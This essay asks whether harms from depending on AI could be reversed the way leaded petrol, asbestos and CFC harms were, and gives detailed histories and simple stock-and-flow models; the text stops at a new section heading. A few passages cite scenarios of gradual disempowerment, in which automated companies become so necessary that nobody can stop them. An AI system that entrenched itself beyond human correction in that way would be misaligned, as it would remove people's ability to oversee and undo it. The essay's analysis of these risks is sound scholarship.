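# Can AI dependence be reversed the way lead, asbestos and CFC harms were?

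## What it takes to stop and undo a slow harm

Leaded petrol, asbestos and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were in use for decades before most governments accepted how much damage they did. Bans, treaties and replacement products have since cut their use, and have ended the use of leaded petrol in road vehicles. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often cite these substances to show that a society can give up a harmful technology, or to show how long that takes. Few ask directly whether people could stop and undo any harm from depending on AI, as they did with these substances.

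A person, organisation or society depends on AI if it would suffer major losses by stopping its use, or could no longer do the work without it. Such dependence need not be harmful, just as most people depend on electricity and are better off for it. The concern is that it may bring deskilling, epistemic erosion or gradual disempowerment. Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after a tool has taken over some or all of it. Epistemic erosion is a decline in a society's ability to find out what is true and agree on it. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. Researchers can look for deskilling among people who use AI today, but they can't settle whether gradual disempowerment will happen by studying present users, because it is a projection.

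Fuel companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines from knocking, a premature ignition that wastes power. Lead from exhaust polluted town air and harmed children's brain development. Algeria, the last country to ban leaded petrol, did so only in 2021, according to Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline*. Builders valued asbestos, a mineral fibre, for its strength and heat resistance, but people who breathe in the fibres can develop lung cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs, often decades later. Manufacturers put synthetic chemicals called CFCs into refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol sprays. Researchers warned in 1974 that CFCs might destroy the ozone that screens out harmful sunlight, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production to zero on a schedule.

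### Who has compared AI with these substances

Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain compared AI with asbestos at a medical conference in 2019. He said that both turn up in many places without anyone having chosen to install them, and that people may come to regret the effects when it is already "too hard to get it all out" (Berkman Klein Center, *Will artificial intelligence replace doctors?*, 2019). He later applied the comparison to AI in health care "done wrong" (Berkman Klein Center, 2020).

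The writer Cory Doctorow compares AI to asbestos in a prediction about jobs. Futurism's *Cory Doctorow Says the AI Industry Is About to Collapse* quotes his argument that employers will replace workers with AI, the money for running the AI will dry up, and by then the workers will have retrained, retired or given up looking. In *AI companies will fail. We can salvage something from the wreckage*, Doctorow expects the removal to take "a generation or more". His premise that AI cannot do these jobs has become less plausible, but his point about the missing workers does not depend on it, because an organisation that withdraws an AI system for any reason has to find somebody who can do the work.

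In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) cite the replacement of CFCs and leaded petrol as evidence that countries can restrict a dangerous technology and steer industry towards a safer one. They propose giving a single international body a monopoly on developing advanced AI, with a moratorium everywhere else. They set aside the political feasibility of the moratorium, although this is the question on which the history of the chemical bans could offer the most evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is more guarded. It attributes the success of the Montreal Protocol to scientific consensus, available alternatives, and money and technology for developing countries, and adds that AI moves faster, involves more diverse actors and has more immediate competitive stakes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses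 CFCs more narrowly, as an analogy for environmental costs that fall on outsiders, such as the emissions of data centres.

Some writers use the comparison to argue for domestic law. Third Bit's *Regulation Works* (2026) treats leaded petrol as the model of a diffuse harm and argues that technology companies should be liable for damage to their users' mental health. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, starts from lead in food, which can do damage over years even though nobody could detect it in a single meal. It concludes that algorithms will eventually need regulation like that for food and drugs.

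*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists lead, asbestos and CFCs among products whose dangers came to light years or decades after people had judged them safe, and argues on that basis for releasing new AI systems slowly. Miller (2024), in *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I*, an essay in the newsletter Changing Lanes, stresses that warnings about leaded gasoline came early. Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist who found the lead additive, had already shown that ethanol would also stop engine knock, but the company could not patent ethanol. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisons, called the additive a public health hazard in 1925, and the industry dismissed her warning. Weinstein (2026), in *AI and Gasoline*, compares large technology companies' deployment of generative AI to the introduction of the same additive. *Making Sense of the Death Race*,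 from If Anyone Builds It, cites Midgley, who gave himself lead poisoning while insisting that lead was safe, as an example of how inventors deceive themselves.

Most of these works are about preventing a harm or controlling AI systems that nobody has built yet. The ones that consider removing AI after it has spread are mostly pessimistic. One of them, Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?*, compares AI to plastics rather than to lead, asbestos or CFCs. It notes that plastic production is still rising despite a century of experience and decades of evidence of pollution, and urges lawmakers to act before AI is as hard to remove.

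The plastics case shows why lead additives, asbestos and CFCs are a biased sample. They are famous partly because governments acted against them, so anyone who reasons from these three alone has picked from the successes. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* says that choosing a comparison for AI also means taking a side on who should govern it. The essay prefers a comparison with PFAS, a family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals now found in water supplies and human blood. It concedes that the comparison is limited because the set of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite, while AI models keep multiplying and a small change to one can alter how safe it is.

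### Three meanings of "reversed"

Reversing a harm can mean three things. The first is that new exposure stops, and this is usually what people mean when they say the world reversed the harm from leaded petrol, because the fuel is no longer sold. The second is that the harm stops growing, so that the number of people who fall ill each year, or the area damaged, no longer rises. The third is that the damage is undone, which a ban may do nothing to achieve. For example, ending the sale of leaded petrol in Algeria did not heal adults whose brains lead had injured in childhood.

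Harm can level off while exposure continues, and it can keep growing for years after exposure ends. Both patterns are easiest to explain in terms of a stock, which is an amount that has built up, and the flows that add to it and drain it.

Suppose a city's soil holds 1,000 units of a pollutant. Traffic adds 50 units a year, and wind and rain remove 5% of the total each year, which is also 50 units, so the amount stays level. Then the city bans the fuel that contains the pollutant, and the inflow drops to zero. The soil loses 50 units in the first year and 47.5 in the second, and the yearly loss keeps shrinking because it is always 5% of what remains. After *t* years, 1,000 × 0.95^*t* units remain, or about 599 after ten years. Half is gone after about 13.5 years, and nine tenths after about 45.

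Partial cuts help less than one might expect. If the city had cut the inflow from 50 units to 25, about 799 units would still have been in the soil after ten years, and the stock would eventually have levelled off near 500.

The legacy stock is what remains in soil, buildings, equipment, the air or bodies after new use has ended, and the speed at which it drains varies enormously. Third Bit describes two London cases that show the range. After the Clean Air Act of 1956 restricted coal burning, the air improved measurably within years. The Thames took far longer. Engineers overhauled sewage treatment in the 1960s, fish began to return to the dead stretches by the early 1970s, and in 1983 somebody caught the first salmon there since the 1820s. Neither recovery could undo the deaths from the smog of December 1952, which killed at least 4,000 people and perhaps 12,000.

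Latency, the time between an exposure and the appearance of the harm it causes, adds a further delay. If a disease takes thirty years to appear, the cases doctors see in the year of a ban come from exposures thirty years earlier. If use of the substance grew during those thirty years, yearly cases will keep rising after the ban, and a government that looked only at the first decade of results would think the ban had failed.

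### Five steps

Finding and repairing a hidden harm takes several kinds of work. The steps below are meant for comparing cases. They overlap in practice, and reform may not always follow them.

1. Notice the harm. Somebody has to see that something is wrong and be able to tell others. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* recounts that toxicologists at DuPont linked PFAS to enlarged livers in rats around 1961, and that the company suppressed the evidence. A harm that only its producer knows about has not reached this step in any useful sense.

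2. Trace its cause. As Third Bit points out, no single tank of leaded petrol caused a measurable injury, and no particular cigarette explains a particular cancer. Investigators have to compare groups. Hill and Doll did so in 1950, when they interviewed hundreds of lung cancer patients and healthy people in London hospitals and found far more smoking among the patients. The method works only if some people have had much less exposure than others.

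3. Decide to act. Knowing the cause does not settle what to do about it, and in 1983 the US National Academy of Sciences advised federal agencies to keep the two questions apart. The gap between them can be long. American cigarette makers paid for research meant to create doubt, and 48 years passed between Hill and Doll's paper and the settlement in which the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion.

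4. Replace the harmful thing. A substitute has to do the same job well enough for users to give up the original. It need not start out that way. Hausenloy and colleagues note that unleaded petrol was at first the less competitive fuel and overtook its rival after governments had restricted leaded petrol.

5. Deal with what remains. This covers the legacy stock and the people already harmed, and it can outlast all the other work by decades.

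### Whether the means of reversal survive

All five steps depend on the knowledge, skills, institutions and political power needed to notice a harm and undo it, which together can be called the capacity to reverse. The chemical bans left that capacity largely intact. When refiners took lead out of petrol, drivers still knew how to drive, laboratories could still measure lead in blood, and legislatures could still pass laws against the companies that sold lead.

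Lead damages the brain, so it could have weakened people's ability to act against it. *TASRA* raises the possibility that widespread mental harm could break down the institutions that rely on mentally healthy people. But decades of lead exposure did not stop governments in sub-Saharan Africa from acting. Nearly every country there still used leaded petrol in 2002, and all of them had banned it by 2006, according to Our World in Data.

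AI dependence could weaken our ability to stop and undo harms, which is the main reason to doubt that it can be reversed the way lead, asbestos and CFC harms were. The substitute for an AI system will often be a person who can do the work, so deskilling would make the fourth step, substitution, harder. Epistemic erosion would make it harder to notice a harm and trace its cause, and a population that had lost political influence might understand the problem but be unable to act.

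In other respects AI looks easier to reverse than a chemical. A company can switch off a service in an afternoon, and the service leaves no residue in anyone's blood. AI may also help investigators find harms they would otherwise miss. Whether these advantages outweigh the effects of dependence is an open question, and the accounts in which they do not are so far hypothetical. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a scenario in which competitive pressure leads companies to hand over more and more tasks to AI, people lose the incentive to learn, and the process becomes "intractable to reverse". In a similar scenario in *TASRA*, automated companies become so necessary to basic needs that nobody can stop them. These scenarios are not evidence that such a process is under way, but they describe a mechanism clearly enough for others to test parts of it.

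The soil example can show what testing would have to look for. This time, the 1,000 units are people who can do some skilled job without AI. Each year 50 newcomers finish training and 5% of the total retire. If employers stop training because AI does the beginners' work, about 599 skilled people remain after ten years, and people may not notice the shortage for most of that decade. If employers then start training 50 people a year again, there are still only about 760 skilled people ten years later. That figure assumes that enough of the remaining 599 are willing to teach, and that 50 people a year want to learn a job that a machine has been doing for a decade.

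## Leaded petrol: a century from first use to last sale

On 9 December 1921, chemists at a General Motors laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that a teaspoonful of tetraethyl lead stopped an engine from knocking. Petrol with the additive went on sale in 1923. According to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), service stations in Algeria, the last to sell it for cars, had stopped by July 2021, 99 years and seven months after the discovery. All five steps of a reversal took place in that time, but out of order, because a substitute was available before anyone had traced the harm.

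Lead was attractive because it raised petrol's octane rating more cheaply than ethanol and other alcohols did, as Newell and Rogers explain in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (2003). Petrol with a higher octane rating is less prone to ignite too early, so engineers can build engines that compress it harder and deliver more power. Newell and Rogers add that people were ignorant of the dangers, which is hard to reconcile with the events of 1925.

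### The 1925 conference and the burden of proof

By then workers who made the additive were dying, some after going violently insane. UNEP counts eleven deaths at factories in Ohio, Delaware and New Jersey. The makers suspended sales on 5 May 1925, and the US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called a conference for 20 May. He told the participants that no federal law allowed the Public Health Service to control interstate shipments of tetraethyl lead, even if it proved harmful.

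Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, wanted such a law and told the conference that lead was as serious a menace to public health as infectious disease. According to the European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, he also predicted that conditions would worsen gradually and that the poisoning would come on insidiously. But he had little data. Most of the figures at the conference came from the companies or from government studies they had sponsored.

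Robert Kehoe, a physician General Motors had hired the year before to investigate the factory poisonings, then promised on the companies' behalf that they would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone could show an actual danger to the public. Until then, he argued, nobody should abandon such a useful product on the basis of opinion. The medical director of a New York hospital proposed the opposite rule, that the fuel should stay off the market until somebody had shown it was not poisonous.

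Kehoe's rule prevailed. In January 1926, a committee of seven experts reported that it saw "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that wider and longer use might cause chronic disease that its brief study could not have detected, and it asked for the research to continue. The Public Health Service declined to pay for that research and, on Kehoe's advice, left it to the industry. Sales resumed in June 1926.

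Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, explains why this arrangement suited the makers. They would have been right to sell lead if it turned out to be harmless, and if it turned out to be harmful, the proof would take many years, during which the public would carry the risk. The makers could also influence how long the proof took, because they paid for most of the research. The lead industry built Kehoe's laboratory, financed most of his studies and paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the University of Cincinnati. Kehoe wrote that the laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels of lead.

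Kehoe taught that lead was a natural part of the human environment and that the body generally got rid of as much as it took in. He also held that young children did not suffer lead poisoning below roughly 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dL). The US threshold for following up a child is now 3.5 µg/dL. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson made the first effective challenge, estimating that Americans carried at least 100 times the natural amount of lead. By the early 1970s, American petrol contained more than 270,000 tons of lead a year. In editorial comments for a 1975 volume on lead, J. F. Cole still held that ignorance of its effects was "a reason for continued research but not a reason for stringent restrictions".

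### Why the United States began to remove lead

Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, and the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) soon had two reasons to act on lead. The metal harmed health, and it disabled catalytic converters, which turn pollutants into less harmful gases. Carmakers had chosen converters to meet limits on other exhaust gases. New cars with converters needed petrol with no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon, while leaded petrol could contain up to 4 grams. From the 1975 model year, these cars had fuel inlets that only an unleaded nozzle would fit.

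The other reason was health. Two of the agency's newest employees, Bridbord and Hanson, drafted a rule to cut the lead in petrol for older cars, and later described the work in a memoir, *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009). Opponents said no health rule was necessary because cars with converters would gradually replace the rest. Bridbord and Hanson answered that this would take too long, and that somebody might yet invent a clean engine that ran on leaded fuel.

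The evidence for the rule was thinner than the case's later reputation suggests. The first proposal, in 1972, relied on an equation relating lead in air to lead in blood, and critics found real weaknesses in it. Bridbord rebuilt the argument around contaminated dirt and dust near roads, which small children swallow, and the agency no longer tied the rule to a particular level of lead in the air. The federal health department still opposed the rule, and its secretary wrote to a senator that there was no firm evidence of harm to the general public.

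The agency issued the rule in December 1973. Three appeals judges set it aside in January 1975, but the full court upheld it in March 1976. The agency had argued that the Clean Air Act allowed it to take precautions without irrefutable evidence of harm. Half a century after the conference, the additive's makers could no longer insist on Kehoe's standard of proof.

Industry had forecast severe costs. *Our impact*, by the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, says Phillips Petroleum expected unleaded petrol to require $8 to $15 billion of investment in refineries. Witnesses at the hearings warned that as many as 50 refineries might close. Bridbord and Hanson know of one small, old refinery that closed, purportedly because of the rules.

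Their memoir presents the rule as a victory for independent science, which it partly was. But Newell and Rogers attribute the decline of leaded petrol largely to the replacement of old cars by new ones that could not use it. By the early 1980s, the rules and the new cars together had cut the lead in petrol by about 80%. Much of the exposure ended because lead was incompatible with another useful product, the catalytic converter. Anyone who hopes to repeat this success with AI has to ask what useful product would be incompatible with dependence on it.

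### What replaced the lead

Refiners replaced lead with a mix of additives and refinery processes. Newell and Rogers estimate that in the final part of the US phase-down, other additives, such as MTBE, supplied about a third of the octane that lead had provided. Isomerisation, a refinery process that rearranges fuel molecules into shapes that resist knock, supplied about 40%, and other refinery processes supplied most of the rest. Drivers had little to learn beyond which pump to use.

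*Ethyl lead gas history* describes how executives in the 1920s falsely claimed that there was no alternative to leaded petrol, although General Motors' own chemist had shown that ethanol would work. The higher cost of the alternatives was enough to keep them out of use until governments restricted lead.

Investment in the replacements also changed the politics. In 1981 the Reagan administration announced a review of the lead limits and was widely expected to loosen them. Loeb notes in *Leading the Charge* that many refiners who had fought regulation since the 1920s now opposed the White House's plan to relax the limits. Several large refiners had already bought equipment that let them use less lead than the rules allowed, so weaker rules would have helped their smaller competitors. In 1982 the Environmental Protection Agency tightened the limits instead.

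The US Environmental Protection Agency made the limits easier for refineries to meet by letting them trade lead allowances. A refinery that used less lead than the limit could sell its unused allowance to one that used more. Under the 1982 limit of 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol, for example, a refinery that made a million gallons at 0.9 grams per gallon could sell an allowance of 200,000 grams. The limit fell to 0.5 grams during 1985 and 0.1 in 1986, and trading ended soon afterwards. The United States banned lead in road fuel from 1996.

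### How closely children's blood followed

In the late 1970s, half of American children aged one to five had more than 15 µg/dL of lead in their blood. The median fell to 3 in 1988–1994, 1.9 in 1999–2002 and 0.6 by 2017–2020, according to the federal table *Lead in the blood of children*. Levels also fell among the most exposed children, with the 95th percentile dropping from 29 µg/dL to 2.1.

The timing points to petrol as the main cause of the fall in blood lead, although lead in food and paint was also declining. Between 1976 and 1980, lead in American petrol and lead in American blood fell nearly in parallel, and the same pattern appeared in other countries that acted in different years. Shanghai began its phase-out in 1997. According to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*, the share of its children with blood lead above 10 µg/dL fell from 57.8%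 that year to 25.7% the next, and to 5.8% by 2006.

The phase-down also made the harm easier to study. In 1979 the paediatrician Herbert Needleman linked lead in schoolchildren's teeth to lower IQ and behavioural problems. But as Bridbord and Hanson point out, nobody could have identified the effects of blood lead below 10 µg/dL while almost every American child was above it. Researchers had no group with lower exposure to use for comparison until the government had begun to act. If a harm from AI reached nearly everyone at once, researchers would have the same difficulty.

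### The rest of the world

Rich countries banned leaded petrol first, though the date of the earliest ban is uncertain. *Finally, the end of leaded gas* (Lobet, 2021) puts Japan's ban in 1980, while Our World in Data gives 1986. Austria, Canada and Sweden were also early. Germany completed its phase-out in 1996, Britain in 1999 and China in 2000.

In 2002, drivers in 117 countries could still buy leaded petrol, including everywhere in Africa. That year a group of governments, oil companies, campaigners and UN officials set up the Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles to end its sale. Many of the remaining obstacles were practical. Some refineries lacked the equipment to make unleaded petrol, so oil engineers in the partnership designed solutions for individual plants. Where a refinery would not change, the partnership went to its customers. Rob de Jong, who led the UN side of the work,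 told Lobet that his team started with Rwanda, Burundi, Uganda and Tanzania rather than asking Kenya to invest in its refinery. Those four countries then told Kenya they would buy fuel elsewhere unless it supplied unleaded.

Many drivers believed that unleaded petrol would ruin their engines. Newell and Rogers note that some older cars did need a little lead to protect their valve seats. The partnership published a study to rebut the general claim and trained pump attendants to reassure customers. It also paid for blood tests in Ghana and Kenya, which found dangerous levels of lead in children. It showed ministers maps with countries using leaded petrol in red and those using unleaded in blue.

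Sub-Saharan Africa had phased out leaded petrol by 2006. The remaining countries, mostly in North Africa, the Middle East and Asia, took another 15 years. Part of the resistance came from Innospec, the last known maker of tetraethyl lead, which pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it. De Jong believed the bribes in Indonesia were meant to build up a stockpile, so that refineries would want drivers to keep using leaded fuel. By 2016 only Algeria, Yemen and Iraq still used leaded petrol. Algeria's state oil company stopped making leaded petrol after a government announcement in September 2020, and the country then spent ten months cleaning its tanks and distribution network.

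These bans apply to road vehicles. Some small aircraft still burned leaded fuel in 2022, according to Our World in Data, and a review published that year, *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK*, called for action against it.

### The lead that stayed behind

Lead does not break down, so the lead emitted in car exhaust remains in the environment. The concentration in central London's air fell from 500–600 nanograms per cubic metre to about 300 during the 1980s, and to about 20 by 2000. In the summer of 2018, researchers measured 8 nanograms on Marylebone Road, according to Imperial College London's *Lead from leaded petrol persists in London air despite '90s ban*. That is within British air quality targets but around 50 times the natural level, and it had barely changed since 2010.

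To find out where this lead came from, the team collected 18 samples of airborne particles at street level on Marylebone Road and 20 from a rooftop in South Kensington between 2014 and 2018. They then measured the lead isotopes, which are forms of the element that differ slightly in mass. Three of lead's four stable isotopes build up as uranium and thorium decay, so the mix in an ore depends partly on the deposit's age. British petrol contained lead from very old deposits, mainly in Australia and Canada, which had an unusually low ratio of lead-206 to lead-207. Lead from coal and British soil has a higher ratio.

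A sample that mixes the two will have a ratio in between, which shows the share of each. Suppose that petrol lead had a ratio of 1.07 and all other lead a ratio of 1.17. Air with a ratio of 1.13 would then contain about 40% petrol lead, because 1.13 is four tenths of the way from 1.17 to 1.07. With the real measurements, the team estimated 32 to 43%, give or take about ten percentage points. The London particles also matched road dust and topsoil, which suggests that wind and traffic keep lifting old lead back into the air.

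The method is limited because it treats all lead from other sources as one group, and the signatures of modern sources increasingly overlap. The amount in circulation is much less certain than the share. The researchers told Chemistry World that between 45 and 800 kilograms of lead from soil and road dust returns to London's air each year. They do not yet know whether this lead harms anyone's health.

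The lead that petrol left in the environment clears at very different speeds from place to place. The surface of the North Atlantic lost most of its excess lead within a few decades. In New Orleans, median soil lead fell from 99 to 54 milligrams per kilogram over about 15 years, according to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*. That is roughly 4% a year, close to the rate in the previous section's invented city. Lead in London's air shows no such steady decline. Covering contaminated soil with clean soil has reduced children's blood lead in New Orleans, but doing this across a whole country would be a huge task.

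### The people already exposed

The longest-lasting damage is in people. *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimated that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had, as small children, blood lead levels above 5 µg/dL, the official level of concern in 2015. Practically all of those born between 1966 and 1975 had exceeded that level.

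For the years from 1976 onwards, the researchers used national surveys that had measured lead in the blood of 11,616 children. No such surveys existed for earlier years, so they estimated blood lead back to 1940 from its relationship with leaded petrol consumption between 1976 and 1993. They then combined the results with population records to count how many people from each birth year were still alive.

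They also estimated the effect on intelligence by applying the IQ losses that earlier studies had found at each level of blood lead. The total was 824 million points, an average of 2.6 per person and 5.9 for those born between 1966 and 1970. Nobody measured these losses directly in the 170 million. For people born before the surveys, the researchers assumed that petrol and blood lead had the same relationship in 1950 as in 1980, although soil, paint and pipes may have contributed differently. The surveys tested each child only once, so they could not show how long a high level had lasted. The total includes the effects of lead from every source, although petrol was the largest source for most of the period. The same researchers used this approach in a 2024 follow-up on mental illness, which Duke Today describes in *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health*, and it has similar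 limits.

Even if the IQ estimate is far off, the number of exposed people will fall slowly, as they die. McFarland and colleagues project that about 150 million Americans with high early exposure will still be alive in 2030, and no treatment restores the IQ they lost.

### Lead from other sources

Ending leaded petrol did not end lead poisoning. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of present childhood exposure at more than $3.4 trillion a year worldwide and cites an estimate of about 900,000 deaths from lead in 2019. In many low- and middle-income countries, blood lead levels stopped falling after the first gains from unleaded petrol, and in some they have risen again.

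Much of the new exposure comes from car batteries and other lead–acid batteries, which use about 85% of the lead the world produces. The world now produces around 16 million tons of lead a year, while leaded petrol released some nine million tons in its entire history. Most of the lead in a battery stays inside it, but informal recyclers break batteries open with little protection for themselves or their neighbours. There may be 10,000 to 30,000 informal recycling sites, affecting 6 to 17 million people. Burning coal also adds lead to the air, and about half of all countries still allow the sale of lead paint.

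Some of these sources are easier to remove than others. In Bangladesh, traders had been colouring turmeric with lead chromate, and some samples contained up to 500 times the national limit for lead. A campaign of food testing and public education got the contaminated spice off the market. Batteries are harder to remove because demand for them is growing as the world electrifies.

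## CFCs: the treaty that worked and the emissions that continued

Thomas Midgley, the chemist who put lead into petrol, also led the team that developed CFCs as refrigerants in 1928. CFCs were safer than the gases refrigerators used at the time, such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. CFCs were neither poisonous nor flammable and hardly reacted with anything. That stability later turned out to be the problem, because it lets CFCs last long enough in the lower atmosphere to drift up into the stratosphere, where most of the world's ozone is.

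There, ultraviolet light splits the molecule and frees its chlorine. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what would follow. A chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone (O₃), which leaves ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide (ClO). When the chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms pair up and the chlorine goes free:

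Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom emerges from the cycle unchanged and can repeat it thousands of times before another reaction binds it in a different compound. A small amount of CFC can therefore destroy a great deal of ozone.

Ozone losses are much worse over Antarctica. In winter, a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere (NOAA, 2026). Reactions on the cloud particles convert chlorine into forms that destroy ozone when the sun returns in spring.

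### From warning to treaty

Molina and Rowland expected ozone to thin slowly around the world, and nobody predicted a hole over Antarctica. In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their Halley station had fallen by about a third, from around 300 Dobson units to 200. (A hundred Dobson units equal a one-millimetre layer of pure ozone at ground level.) They could detect the drop because the station had routinely taken the same measurement since the 1950s. A NASA satellite had also recorded low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

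Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later. That was quick compared with the response to leaded petrol, but less so counting from the first warnings. Resources for the Future's *Negotiating Agreements on Global Change* calls the treaty the product of a seventeen-year process.

Few companies made CFCs, which helped. DuPont alone produced roughly half of the American supply in the mid-1980s, according to MIT Technology Review. The industry fought regulation at first and then changed sides. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) attributes DuPont's change of position largely to its commercial interests. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and an international agreement would open a market for newer, more expensive chemicals. In GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, the international relations scholar Adil Najam adds that American and European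 producers faced growing competition from Mexico, India, China and South Africa, and expected to switch to substitutes faster than those rivals could. The companies that had to give up CFCs were thus well placed to sell the substitutes, which may not be true of companies that sell AI.

Accounts differ on how ready the substitutes were. Jehn (2026) says the big producers backed a phase-out only after they had found substitutes. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, says they brought substitutes to market after the treaty, and DuPont says it spent $500 million developing them in the years that followed. These accounts are compatible if the companies knew by 1987 which chemicals were likely to work but had no reason to build factories for them until governments restricted CFCs.

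Sources also disagree about the role of public alarm. Jehn credits public pressure for the early national rules in Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden and the United States, while Japan, France, Italy, Britain and the Soviet Union, all major producers, resisted. But Dialogue Earth cites an American poll from the winter of 1987–88 in which ozone ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, behind farm runoff and contaminated tap water. The poll is good evidence that the treaty did not need a frightened public, but weaker evidence about the 1970s, when the United States banned most CFC aerosols.

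The ozone hole was measurable evidence of damage, but scientists had not yet established that CFCs were the cause when negotiators signed the treaty in September 1987. That month, research aircraft flying through the hole measured chlorine monoxide rising where ozone fell. In March 1988, after an international panel had reviewed the evidence, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. By signing when they did, governments accepted a much lower standard of proof than the one Robert Kehoe had won for lead in 1925. The US Senate ratified the treaty unanimously, according to Senate testimony by Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator.

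### How the Protocol works

The treaty limits how much of each chemical a country may produce and consume. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so officials can calculate it from factory and customs records without tracking individual refrigerators.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol required only a 50% cut in CFCs by 1999, according to The Foreign Service Journal's *Climate Change Negotiations* (2010). In London in 1990, the parties agreed to reach zero by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries up to the start of 1996. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person had until 2010.

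Those changes were possible because the drafters expected to revise the treaty. Panels of scientists, engineers and economists review the evidence at least every four years. The parties can speed up cuts to a chemical already on the list by agreeing on an adjustment, which binds every member without a new round of ratification. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties revised the treaty in one or both of these ways seven times between 1990 and 2016. The Foreign Service Journal calls this flexibility perhaps the treaty's greatest strength.

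Members of the Montreal Protocol may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. A country that stayed out would have lost more suppliers and customers as more countries joined. All 198 possible parties are now members.

The Multilateral Fund, which the parties set up in 1990, pays developing countries for the extra cost of switching. An expert panel estimated that the fund would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left unspent from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, calls the sum adequate.

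The treaty exempted some uses. Makers of asthma inhalers could keep using CFCs for years after the general ban, and exporters may still fumigate goods with methyl bromide, an ozone-destroying pesticide, to keep pests from crossing borders. Chemical plants may use substances the treaty controls as raw material, an exemption that has led to much higher emissions than the negotiators expected.

By the secretariat's count, the parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

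### Substitutes that needed substitutes

Industry replaced CFCs in many uses with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). These contain hydrogen, which makes them break down more easily, so most of the gas never reaches the stratosphere. The rest still carries chlorine there, and the parties soon scheduled HCFCs for phase-out too. The next replacements, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), contain no chlorine and have little effect on ozone, but many of them are powerful greenhouse gases.

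By 2016 HFC use was growing by 10–15% a year, partly because the treaty was pushing companies towards HFCs. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) gives a projection that, without new limits, yearly HFC emissions would almost triple between 2020 and 2050, from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to 4.26 billion. In October 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties agreed to cut HFC production and consumption by 80–85%. Most rich countries have until 2036 and the last group of developing countries until 2047.

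The Kigali Amendment extended the Montreal Protocol to HFCs, which do not deplete ozone. Negotiators justified this under the Protocol's parent agreement, the 1985 Vienna Convention, which also covers climate changes that affect the ozone layer. The practical reason for using the Protocol was that it already had suitable schedules, panels and a fund. allAfrica reported in November 2026 that 176 parties had ratified the amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

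The succession from CFCs to HFCs is a warning about substitutes in general, because each replacement solved the problem people were looking at but left or created another. The climate still benefited on balance, because CFCs are themselves strong greenhouse gases. The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), the treaty science panel's four-yearly review, estimates that the controls on ozone-depleting substances will avoid 0.5–1°C of warming by mid-century, compared with an extreme scenario in which emissions kept growing by 3–3.5% a year.

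### Why the air clears slowly

A gas's atmospheric lifetime is the average time a molecule stays in the air before something breaks it down. If emissions stop completely, the share left after *t* years is e^(−*t*/τ), where τ is the lifetime. CFC-11, mostly used to make insulating foam, has a lifetime of about 52 years. For CFC-12, the common refrigerant, it is about 102. Fifty years after the last emission, the air would still hold

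e^(−50/52) ≈ 38% of the CFC-11

e^(−50/102) ≈ 61% of the CFC-12

Half of the CFC-12 would remain after 71 years. No policy can speed this up, because nobody has a practical way to remove CFCs from the open air.

Concentrations have fallen more slowly than the formula gives because emissions continued. Without emissions, CFC-11 would decline by about 1.9% a year. The fastest decline on record, in 2019 and early 2020, was 1.0% a year, according to NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature's 18 February 2021* (2021). New emissions were therefore replacing nearly half of the CFC-11 that broke down, nine years after the worldwide ban on production.

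### Banks: the CFCs still in foam and equipment

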